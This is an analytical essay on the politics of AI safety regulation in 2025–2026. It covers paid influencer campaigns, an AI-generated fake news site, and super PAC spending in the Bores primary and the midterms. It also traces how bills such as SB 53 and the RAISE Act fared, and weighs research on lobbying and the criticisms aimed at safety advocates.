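Most of the paid messages that reporters have documented do not mention scientists. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying for social media posts. The campaign had offered her the work too, according to Obsolete. According to *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, The Insider's Russian-language account of her report, lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation, and marketing agencies then offered $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In one suggested text, the creator has just learned that China could get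 her children's data and take American jobs.

One of the first-stage posts, from an Instagram account with 1.4 million followers, had an advertising label that did not name the sponsor. The Insider later found that someone had added a line about a partnership with Build American AI. OpenAI again denied giving Build American AI or Leading the Future any support, and Palantir denied funding them. WIRED could not get a comment from Perplexity or Andreessen Horowitz.

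These videos give viewers a reason to think that slowing AI down would be dangerous, so they may discount a safety expert's advice without doubting the expert's honesty.

Build American AI also pays for the appearance of popular support. It has publicised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up and help "beat China". Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future answered Transformer's questions about the campaign. The sign-ups are presumably real, but responding to an advertisement shows much less commitment than calling a congressman.

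The Midas Project described the largest documented campaign on 16 November 2026. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" taken money to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The evidence is the links they shared, which sent readers to the articles through a tracking address that recorded the influencer and the campaign. Many of the destination pages named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the visit. Urban Legend's terms from 2023 promise creators fees for the clicks, sign-ups or donations they bring in. One influencer who had shared over a hundred such links also invited her followers to sign up as paid influencers.

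This is good evidence that the influencers belonged to a paid promotion scheme. It doesn't prove that each of them was paid for each post, which is why Model Republic wrote "likely". The clients are harder to identify. One post was disclosed as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, the group that Sacks backs. Several promoted Nvidia's interests, but Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that there is no conclusive link between the company and the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment. After the Midas Project contacted it, the influencers' new links began to pass through a different tracking address.

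The content of the campaigns is also evidence against a single funder. Model Republic found at least two dozen campaigns on AI, and the most common themes were the administration's line on chips for China and attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". It would be odd for a network partly funded by OpenAI's president to pay for attacks on OpenAI. Three of the promoted articles even took a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims and promoted their messages to the same audience.

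Three other episodes involved safety advocates more directly. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. In October, as the nonprofit began to campaign in public, the account switched from generic jokes to AI. It began sparring with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described AI sceptic who started posting about AI on the same day.

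If one operator ran both accounts, some of what readers took for extremism on the safety side came from its opponents. "Jonathan Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911" two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, according to Obsolete. Matching dates do not prove common ownership, but two matches make coincidence less likely. OpenAI's denial of any support for Build American AI, if true, clears the company but does not identify who wrote the posts.

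The second episode involves a news site, *The Wire by Acutus*. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received questions from one of its reporters, "Michael Chen", who almost certainly does not exist. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which flagged all but three as wholly or partly machine-written. The site's code is stronger evidence, since detectors can be wrong. It contained a button for generating a draft story and a field for instructions to an "AI interviewer". According to the site's records, the median time between the first and last corrections to an article was 44 seconds.

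One article attacked John Sherman, a journalist who campaigns on AI safety, for a remark about burning data centres. Landymore reports in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* that the site had asked clients of Sherman's consulting firm whether they would keep working with him. A threat to someone's income can silence him even if no reader believes the article.

Landymore called the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and OpenAI did not reply to him. The head of a public relations firm had promoted the site's articles, and his firm worked for a consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. But Leading the Future itself wrote on X that, although it had not known of or used the site, one of its outside vendors had apparently used it without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor. Outsiders can't check whether anyone at Leading the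 Future approved the vendor's use of the site, because they can't trace its subcontractors.

In the third episode, in 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on several nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk. Calvin disclosed in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home, and that OpenAI was seeking his private messages with Californian legislators. The Midas Project received one too. Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding its critics. Calvin and Johnston said that Musk did not fund them.

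Companies routinely use subpoenas in lawsuits, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Still, OpenAI in court and Sacks on X were both asking who pays these advocates. A small nonprofit has to hire a lawyer to respond to a subpoena, even if it answers honestly.

### Johnston's study of the September backlash

Johnston's article of 25 September 2026 is the most detailed attempt to find out who drove the attacks after Coxon resigned. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X, and identified dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is suspect, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

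He next plotted how often the accounts used each line of attack over time. All nine predated Coxon's resignation, and each spiked immediately after it. Finally, he charted which accounts posted about which subjects on which days, and looked at the accounts' connections. He concluded that an overlapping web of accounts had produced and amplified much of the criticism. It included the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and *All-In*.

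Johnston has a stake in the result because he runs a watchdog that campaigns against these companies, one of which had subpoenaed it. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread warnings about AI. The posts are public, so anyone can check whether he quoted them fairly. His stake matters more for his decisions about which material to collect and how to label it.

The bigger weakness is that he collected the sample through keyword searches for attacks on safety advocates. Such a sample can show which attackers posted most, but not what share of all the criticism came from people with industry ties. That would require counting everyone who criticised Coxon, including the many who did so once, in their own words, to a few hundred followers. His sample includes frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a few on the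 left, such as Jim Stewartson, who think the fears are industry hype.

The argument that courts can already make AI companies pay for the harm they cause is an ordinary policy position. Counting it with the "doomer cult" posts makes the campaign look larger and nastier than it was.

The spike in posts is the weakest evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread had 173 million views when Johnston wrote, and Amodei published his call to slow AI development four days after the thread. Anyone with an opinion about AI safety had a reason to post that week, and people who already disliked effective altruism would have posted what they already believed without coordinating. Johnston himself thinks Amodei's essay explains the sudden interest in METR.

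People who stood to gain from light regulation were therefore among the loudest critics, and they amplified one another. Most of them used their own names, as political allies normally do. The study does not show that they directed Roemmele or Adams, or that the backlash would have been small without them.

Sacks's supporters have used the same reasoning against the other side. Amuse on X reported that the *Wall Street Journal* published its story on Coxon about 18 minutes before Coxon posted his thread. Calvin and two other safety advocates, Peter Wildeford and Daniel Kokotajlo, shared the thread within 15 minutes. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $516,000 for Calvin's group and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's in 2025. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic.

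The timing of the newspaper story shows that someone had briefed the *Journal*, which is how exclusive stories usually work. The rest of the evidence is the same kind that Johnston uses: common funders, friendly accounts and a burst of posts after a big event. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. A reader who accepts timing and grants as proof of Sacks's claim of a plot by the safety side would have to accept Johnston's conclusion as well.

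### Telling paid, coordinated and sincere speech apart

Whether attacks are paid for or sincere affects any limit on how credible the experts can become, though a post can be paid for, coordinated and sincere at once. Attacks that exist only because someone pays for them will stop when the funding ends, but sincere ones will continue, and better conduct by the experts is then one of the few things that might change the critics' minds.

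| Kind of speech | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | Contracts, invoices, tracked links, an advertising label, the poster's own admission | The poster agrees with a rich company |
| Coordinated | Shared drafts or instructions; the same odd phrase or the same mistake in many posts; posts that anticipate unannounced news | Many people post about one event on the same day |
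| Sincere | The poster held the view before the money came, keeps it after the money stops, or loses something by holding it | The poster says so |

Payment is the best documented of the three, thanks to Urban Legend's links and the offers to influencers. There is also some evidence of coordination. In January 2026, starting the day after Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, a wave of conservative influencers turned against a bill by Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, to review exports of advanced chips. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* argued that they seemed to be reading from one script. Similar wording is better evidence of coordination than similar timing. But the bill was about chips, and nobody has published comparable evidence for the September attacks on the experts.

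Unusual phrases in the White House memo, such as "The Anthropic knot", could help reveal coordination. If influencers or officials used them in posts before Axios published parts of the memo on 24 September, those people had probably seen the memo or spoken to someone who had. If the phrases appeared only afterwards, the posters could have read them in Axios.

Sincerity is the hardest to establish, as the safety side's own paid creators show. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on creators, according to its application form. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube channel *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. Yet Hank Green, who made the episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, a view his sponsor would not have paid him to promote.

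On the other side, Schachtel writes *The Dossier* and advises a group that wants light regulation. He has accused Humans First, a conservative group that protests against data centres, of being a creation of effective altruists. But in *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* he accepts that much conservative scepticism about AI is entirely genuine. His advisory role is a reason to check his reporting on Humans First, but it doesn't show that he would have written anything different without it.

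It may soon be easier to tell whether the influencers are sincere than whether the writers are. Urban Legend's latest AI campaign ended on 10 November 2026, according to Model Republic. If the people who shared its links keep attacking "doomers" through the winter without tracked links, most of them probably meant what they said, but if they drop the subject, money had probably kept them interested.

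## Did political money make it costly for lawmakers to act on safety advice?

Paid influencers try to change what people think of safety experts, but a super PAC can stop politicians from following the experts' advice without damaging the experts' reputations. A state senator may think Bengio is honest and right about the danger but still refuse to sponsor the bill he recommends because she expects a rich group to spend millions against her in the next election.

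The cryptocurrency industry showed how to do this through its super PAC, Fairshake. As Sledge explains, Fairshake built up a very large fund, punished candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and he lost. Transformer saw Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores as an attempt to make a similar example of him. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of acting on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

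The political risk of defying such a group depends on how likely it is to attack and how many votes the candidate would lose. The advertisements don't need to mention AI, because candidates know who paid for them and why. Koltai found that they often didn't mention it. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm told voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm was praising a Texan for his loyalty to MAGA. Public First's committees also changed their line on Trump to suit the audience when they advertised for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* describes the same practice among crypto and pro-Israel groups.

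### The Bores race

Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up, in a district so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the winner. His programme was close to what many safety experts want, with mandatory reporting and independent safety testing for the most advanced models, and emergency plans with a possible "kill switch". In April he added a tax on AI use and on shares in leading AI companies, which would fund direct payments to make up for lost jobs.

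Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. One early advertisement addressed policy, claiming that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation (WYSU, 2026). Others attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and for accepting donations from its employees. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given $250,000 to Leading the Future's Republican arm, as The Nation pointed out. A voter could have turned against Bores over Palantir while agreeing with everything he said about AI.

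Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by 39 percent to 35. Saltonstall and Seltz (2026) reported in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* that the count shortly before midnight was 40,106 votes to 35,822.

The published spending totals disagree, mainly because they cover different committees or stop at different dates. At an earlier point in the race, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* gave about $11 million from Public First alone. City & State (2026) used Politico's figure of about $18 million for Anthropic-linked groups and a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, and Fortune (2026) put the whole pro-safety side at $19 million. The committees' separate figures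 add up to Fortune's total:

| Committee | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back (Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (AI workers and people linked to EA and AI safety) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Stand For New York (Michael Bloomberg) | For Lasher | $10 million |
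| Other groups | Various | About $2 million |

The last row is what remains of the $39 million in outside spending that Gothamist found in the federal filings. The figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC comes from The Nation. NDTV Profit put Public First's spending on Bores at $15 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gave roughly the same figure. The filings better support the lower figure of $13.2 million, because Sledge's October analysis of them put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which is $13.2 million plus Think Big's $8.1 million. The higher figure may include money that Public First passed to other groups, but nobody has published a breakdown. On the lower figure, Bores accounted for about half of Public First's recorded spending on federal candidates, rather than well over half.

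Bores's loss is weak evidence that the industry can defeat anyone who regulates it, though some people will treat it as proof. The AI groups that supported him outspent those that opposed him by more than two to one. Lasher also had the support of Bloomberg, a former mayor and former employer of his, who put in more money than Leading the Future did. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom Lasher had also worked, both endorsed him. Lasher was already the favorite when Leading the Future joined the race, with traders on the prediction market Kalshi giving him a 61 percent chance of winning and Bores 10 percent.

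By the day before the vote, Bores's chance of winning had risen to 31 percent. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that he had gained support after coming under attack and that the crypto strategy did not work for AI. The attacks brought him national press coverage and angered donors who then paid for his defence. But he also had months to introduce himself to voters, so it's hard to know how much of the rise came from the attacks.

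The last wave of advertising for Bores seems to have done little. Much of his supporters' spending came towards the end of the race, according to Transformer. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April and no more than four behind in polls in May, some of which showed him ahead. He lost by four points. Either the attacks on him cancelled out the late advertisements, or those advertisements reached people who had already decided.

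Leading the Future's $8 million may still have caused his defeat. The election-night gap was 4,284 votes, so he would have won if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. But Bloomberg's money or Hochul's endorsement could also have moved that many voters, and in a race this close more than one factor can be decisive.

The victory did not give Leading the Future an ally in Congress. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take direction from either of the big AI companies. He had promised to support a national moratorium on data centre construction, and Stan notes that he also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's statement about the result was subdued and did not mention Bores.

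### How likely was an attack?

One expensive defeat deters other politicians only if they think they could be next. By 24 June the network had backed candidates in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and had opposed only Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in November with help from Public First.

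Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Nothing suggests that AI decided the primary, but defying the White House on AI evidently didn't stop Republican voters from nominating him.

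Supporting the industry could also hurt lawmakers politically. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC critical of AI companies, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 for his challenger, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him.

These cases involve people who went ahead. Legislators whom the threat deterred would be harder to find because they never introduced a bill. Someone could look for them by comparing the change in the number of AI bills introduced after August 2025 in the states where Leading the Future said it would operate with the change in similar states where it didn't. A state legislator who read about the $8 million could reasonably have been more worried than Bores, since she couldn't count on $19 million from supporters.

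### The general election

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in November, and 41 of them won (85 percent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent), according to an NDTV Profit report published before two of Leading the Future's races had been called. A group can have a high win rate even if its money has no effect, because it may back candidates who would have won anyway.

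*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Molly White, who tracks the two industries' spending, counted 74 wins out of 74 where Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 out of 18 where the race was competitive. About half of Fairshake's spending went to the losing side.

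Leading the Future spent about $27.4 million in primaries, according to UA.News, and about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The network's largest general election spending was on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future together spent $4.8 million supporting her, nearly half of the network's general election money. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $500,000 each on Republican House candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost.

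Democrats won almost everywhere that night, and most of the Republicans whom Public First backed lost too, so these defeats don't show that AI money drives voters away. The AI issue probably helped Democrats in places, since 56 percent of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were crucial or a major factor in their choice. But Graham, a Republican, might have lost in such a terrible year for her party whoever paid for her advertisements.

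A few thousand votes matter more in a primary than in a general election. In March Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, by 1,171 votes after Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee. AI money is at least as likely to have decided this race as the Bores race, and here it came from the network that favours stricter rules. Allam was tougher on data centres. She wanted a ten-year national moratorium on building them, while Foushee wanted local officials to decide.

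Winning candidates did not always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's position, stressing American innovation and competitiveness, though he may well have held that view before receiving that support.

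Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser now at the progressive group Groundwork Collective, said after the election that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. He is on the side that won, but the results support his view. White also thinks that the crypto groups' power depended on lawmakers' fear of them and that the midterms have weakened it. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and intends to spend in the 2028 elections.

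### What campaign advertising can do

Political scientists have good reasons to doubt that Leading the Future could have changed many general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Its best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. By then most voters know which party they support, and another leaflet or visit doesn't change that.

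The experiments on campaign contact did find effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party. Contact long before an election sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded by election day. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, so they are weaker evidence about television and online video.

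These findings fit the pattern of spending. According to UA.News' summary, Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it had concentrated on primaries because money there did more to build candidates' name recognition and shape their approach to AI policy. The second aim is the one that matters for safety experts, because a candidate who has taken a group's help, or fears its attacks, may change her position before anyone votes.

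Politicians who believe that $8 million in opposition spending would unseat them will avoid attracting it, even if Kalla and Broockman are right that it would probably change very few votes in a general election. Brown's defeat in the 2024 Ohio Senate race encouraged that belief, but he won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate.

### What happened to the bills

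SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, was somewhat weaker by the time it reached him. That August, after Anthropic lobbied for changes, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm had happened. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

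Wiener came back with a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on a report by the experts Newsom had appointed, including Fei-Fei Li. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a month after Leading the Future launched. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't make developers test their models or build in a way to shut them down.

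The RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of severe harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's law. Developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027.

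In both states, the experts got transparency requirements but not the stronger obligations. Industry lobbying was probably part of the reason. But Newsom had given reasons for rejecting SB 1047's approach, and Hochul may have wanted to match California's rules so that companies could follow one standard. It's hard to attribute either outcome to the super PAC, because it began after the California veto and its campaign against Bores did not stop Hochul from signing his bill.

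Opponents also had ways besides political spending to discourage state AI laws. Trump's executive order of December 2025 also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notifying people, before any court had ruled. But Colorado's original law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the change is little evidence of how lawmakers treat advice on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, had asked him to veto it.

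The industry did worst where it needed Congress to pass something. The Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second Republican attempt that autumn, which failed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a more modest House draft from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

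Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the core of what the experts had won in California and New York. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's rewrite, which adds floor preemption, and that she may go ahead without him.

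At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia said he would bring his Utah bill back in the coming session, and complained that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group that had opposed Connecticut's law, said the industry's real aim was a consistent national approach, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. That could give companies one national standard while preserving the states' gains, but the industry would have to accept stricter rules than it wants.

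### What lobbying buys

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington over about four years. They found only a weak link between which side had more money and which side won. Rich interests were often on both sides, as they are with AI. On most issues, policy did not change.

Money could still do harm. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects what powerful people won in the past, so a group that only has to defend it starts with an advantage. Their sample also included only issues that already had lobbyists, so it would miss any idea that never found a sponsor.

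Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, explain why companies spend so much on lobbying if it changes few minds. In their model, lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. A member of Congress has limited staff time, and lobbyists help her pursue their shared aim by giving her research, draft text and information about how others will vote.

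Suppose her office splits 40 hours a week evenly between AI and housing. A trade group that also wants preemption then supplies another 20 hours of work on AI. She can't use those hours for housing, but she might move ten of her own staff's hours there, leaving 30 hours of work on each issue. The trade group has paid for 20 hours and gained ten more hours of work on AI, but it has made an ally more productive. It would gain nothing by offering the same help to a member who opposes preemption, because that member wouldn't use it.

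On this account, Meta's much larger lobbying budget than the safety groups' can affect the law without changing what any member thinks of the experts, because it helps members who want light rules produce more bills, amendments and speeches. The experts can help their own allies in the same way, and Trahan's audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors may be an example. They need enough staff to do this, but they can do it even if some members don't trust them.

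The experts' side cites more sources than businesses do in written comments to federal agencies, which must usually invite public comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, analyzes 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, using a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In comments of the same length, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

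Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies swamping regulators with technical information through comments alone. But trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more sources than individual businesses did, especially laws and government documents. Citation counts measure how well a comment documents its claims, not whether the comment is right or persuades anyone.

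Better documentation may not bring much influence either. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency can carefully acknowledge an expert's evidence, partly to protect itself in court, and still ignore her advice.

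### Why it is easier to block a law than to pass one

A federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then past the president. If it had an independent 80 percent chance at each of those five stages, it would have about a 33 percent chance of becoming law. An opponent who cut the chance at one stage to 40 percent would halve the bill's overall chance, to about 16 percent. A supporter who wanted to double the overall chance would have to raise the chance at all five stages to about 92 percent.

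The stages a real bill goes through aren't independent, and a popular bill can get through all of them quickly. But the arithmetic shows why a rich opponent can get more from a given sum than a rich supporter can. The opponent needs only one committee chair or enough senators to block a bill, and can accept a weaker bill as a compromise. By the industry's own count, state legislatures had 1,134 AI bills before them in 2025, and 131 became law, though most of the others probably failed for ordinary reasons such as lack of time.

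Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, and for most of 2025 and 2026 this advantage helped the industry in state capitals and hurt it in Washington. States can regulate AI unless federal law stops them, so the industry needed Congress to pass preemption. Its opponents only had to block it, which they did even while Republicans controlled both chambers. Safety experts lose this advantage when they ask Congress for new requirements, such as national audits, because those need 60 votes in the Senate and the support of a president who calls their warnings a hoax.

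Trahan's bill would create federal duties and also remove weaker state laws. If it fails in 2027, the stronger laws in California and New York will remain, unless a court accepts the administration's argument that existing federal authority overrides them. Experts who want more than transparency rules could then go back to the states, where Democrats gained full control of six more governments in November. But Bores's defeat is most likely to worry state lawmakers, whom the experts would need as sponsors.

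## Which of the charges against safety experts are true?

A lawmaker who fears a super PAC can ignore the safety experts more comfortably if she believes they don't deserve a hearing. The experts' critics make five main charges that encourage this belief. Some are about things the experts did, and better conduct would answer them. Others are about facts that no expert can change, or questions on which informed people honestly disagree. Parts of several charges are false.

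Partisan investigators did much of the digging, and they are better at finding connections between people than at showing what those connections imply. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, blamed the alarm of September 2026 on a "premeditated" effort by effective altruists. Its evidence includes that several researchers had accounts on the movement's online forum and that one of them had dated Caroline Ellison, who went to prison over the collapse of FTX. It also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded it, but the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have run it. Reports like this are useful leads, but their factual claims need confirmation from people who don't share their politics.

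### Campaigns that hid their backers

Humans First launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement to give ordinary people a say over AI. Jordan Schachtel wrote in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that "all of it is astroturf", and that effective altruists built it to sell regulation to conservatives who distrust them. Sacks shared the article in a post that drew over 21 million views.

Schachtel was right about much of the origin of Humans First. Two people at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit behind a 2023 letter on the risk of extinction from AI, incorporated the group in January, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which has also funded CAIS, so it had no reason to invent an embarrassing detail. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of Humans First, confirmed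 in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money. People at CAIS had also asked Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser, to suggest a leader for the conservative half. He recommended Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

Kremer became chair in April, when Humans First dropped its left wing and rebranded as a conservative group. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the group had already separated from CAIS when she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. The second claim may be strictly true, but the group still hadn't repaid its CAIS loan by the summer, and she wouldn't tell Transformer how large it was. Moskovitz's philanthropy had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. CAIS wrote on X that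 "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", which was odd given how much of the movement's money it had accepted.

Schachtel was wrong about the people who turned up. In July a Transformer reporter met more than 30 people protesting against a data centre in New Jersey. They were locals with a local grievance, and Humans First had given them a date and a banner. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both, and few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest, learned only that day who Kremer was. There is no record that Humans First paid for the Facebook advertisement that had brought Spaziani in.

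Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August to campaign for a freeze on AI development, had a similar problem. Ornstein became one of its strategists while also working for CAIS, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, which cites The Atlantic. The left wing of Humans First was splitting off at about that time and may have become Irreplaceable. Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week and named no donors on its website. Protos covers cryptocurrency and is plainly hostile to effective altruists, but anyone could check whether the website named donors.

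Irreplaceable did not hide its aims. A recruitment page says the group will "amplify everyday voices on AI" and wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. Irreplaceable sponsored student walkouts on 20 October under its own name, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Organisers expected more than 50 locations to take part. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports that students there were mainly worried about AI surveillance, and that one complained about software that rejects job applicants.

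Paying organisers doesn't make a movement fake, since trade unions pay theirs. Not all of the movement is rich, either. PauseAI, a protest group, says in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that it has spent three years building groups in more than 15 countries on $600,000 in total. But a campaign that speaks for everyday people but won't name its rich backers misleads the public about how much support it has. CAIS could have put its name on Humans First from the first day. It would have lost some conservative support, though probably less than it lost when Schachtel revealed the connection.

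Nobody presented the congressional fellows as grassroots. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created the year before. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation.

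Federal law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of congressional fellows, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, do so too. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme didn't pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their views on AI risk. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

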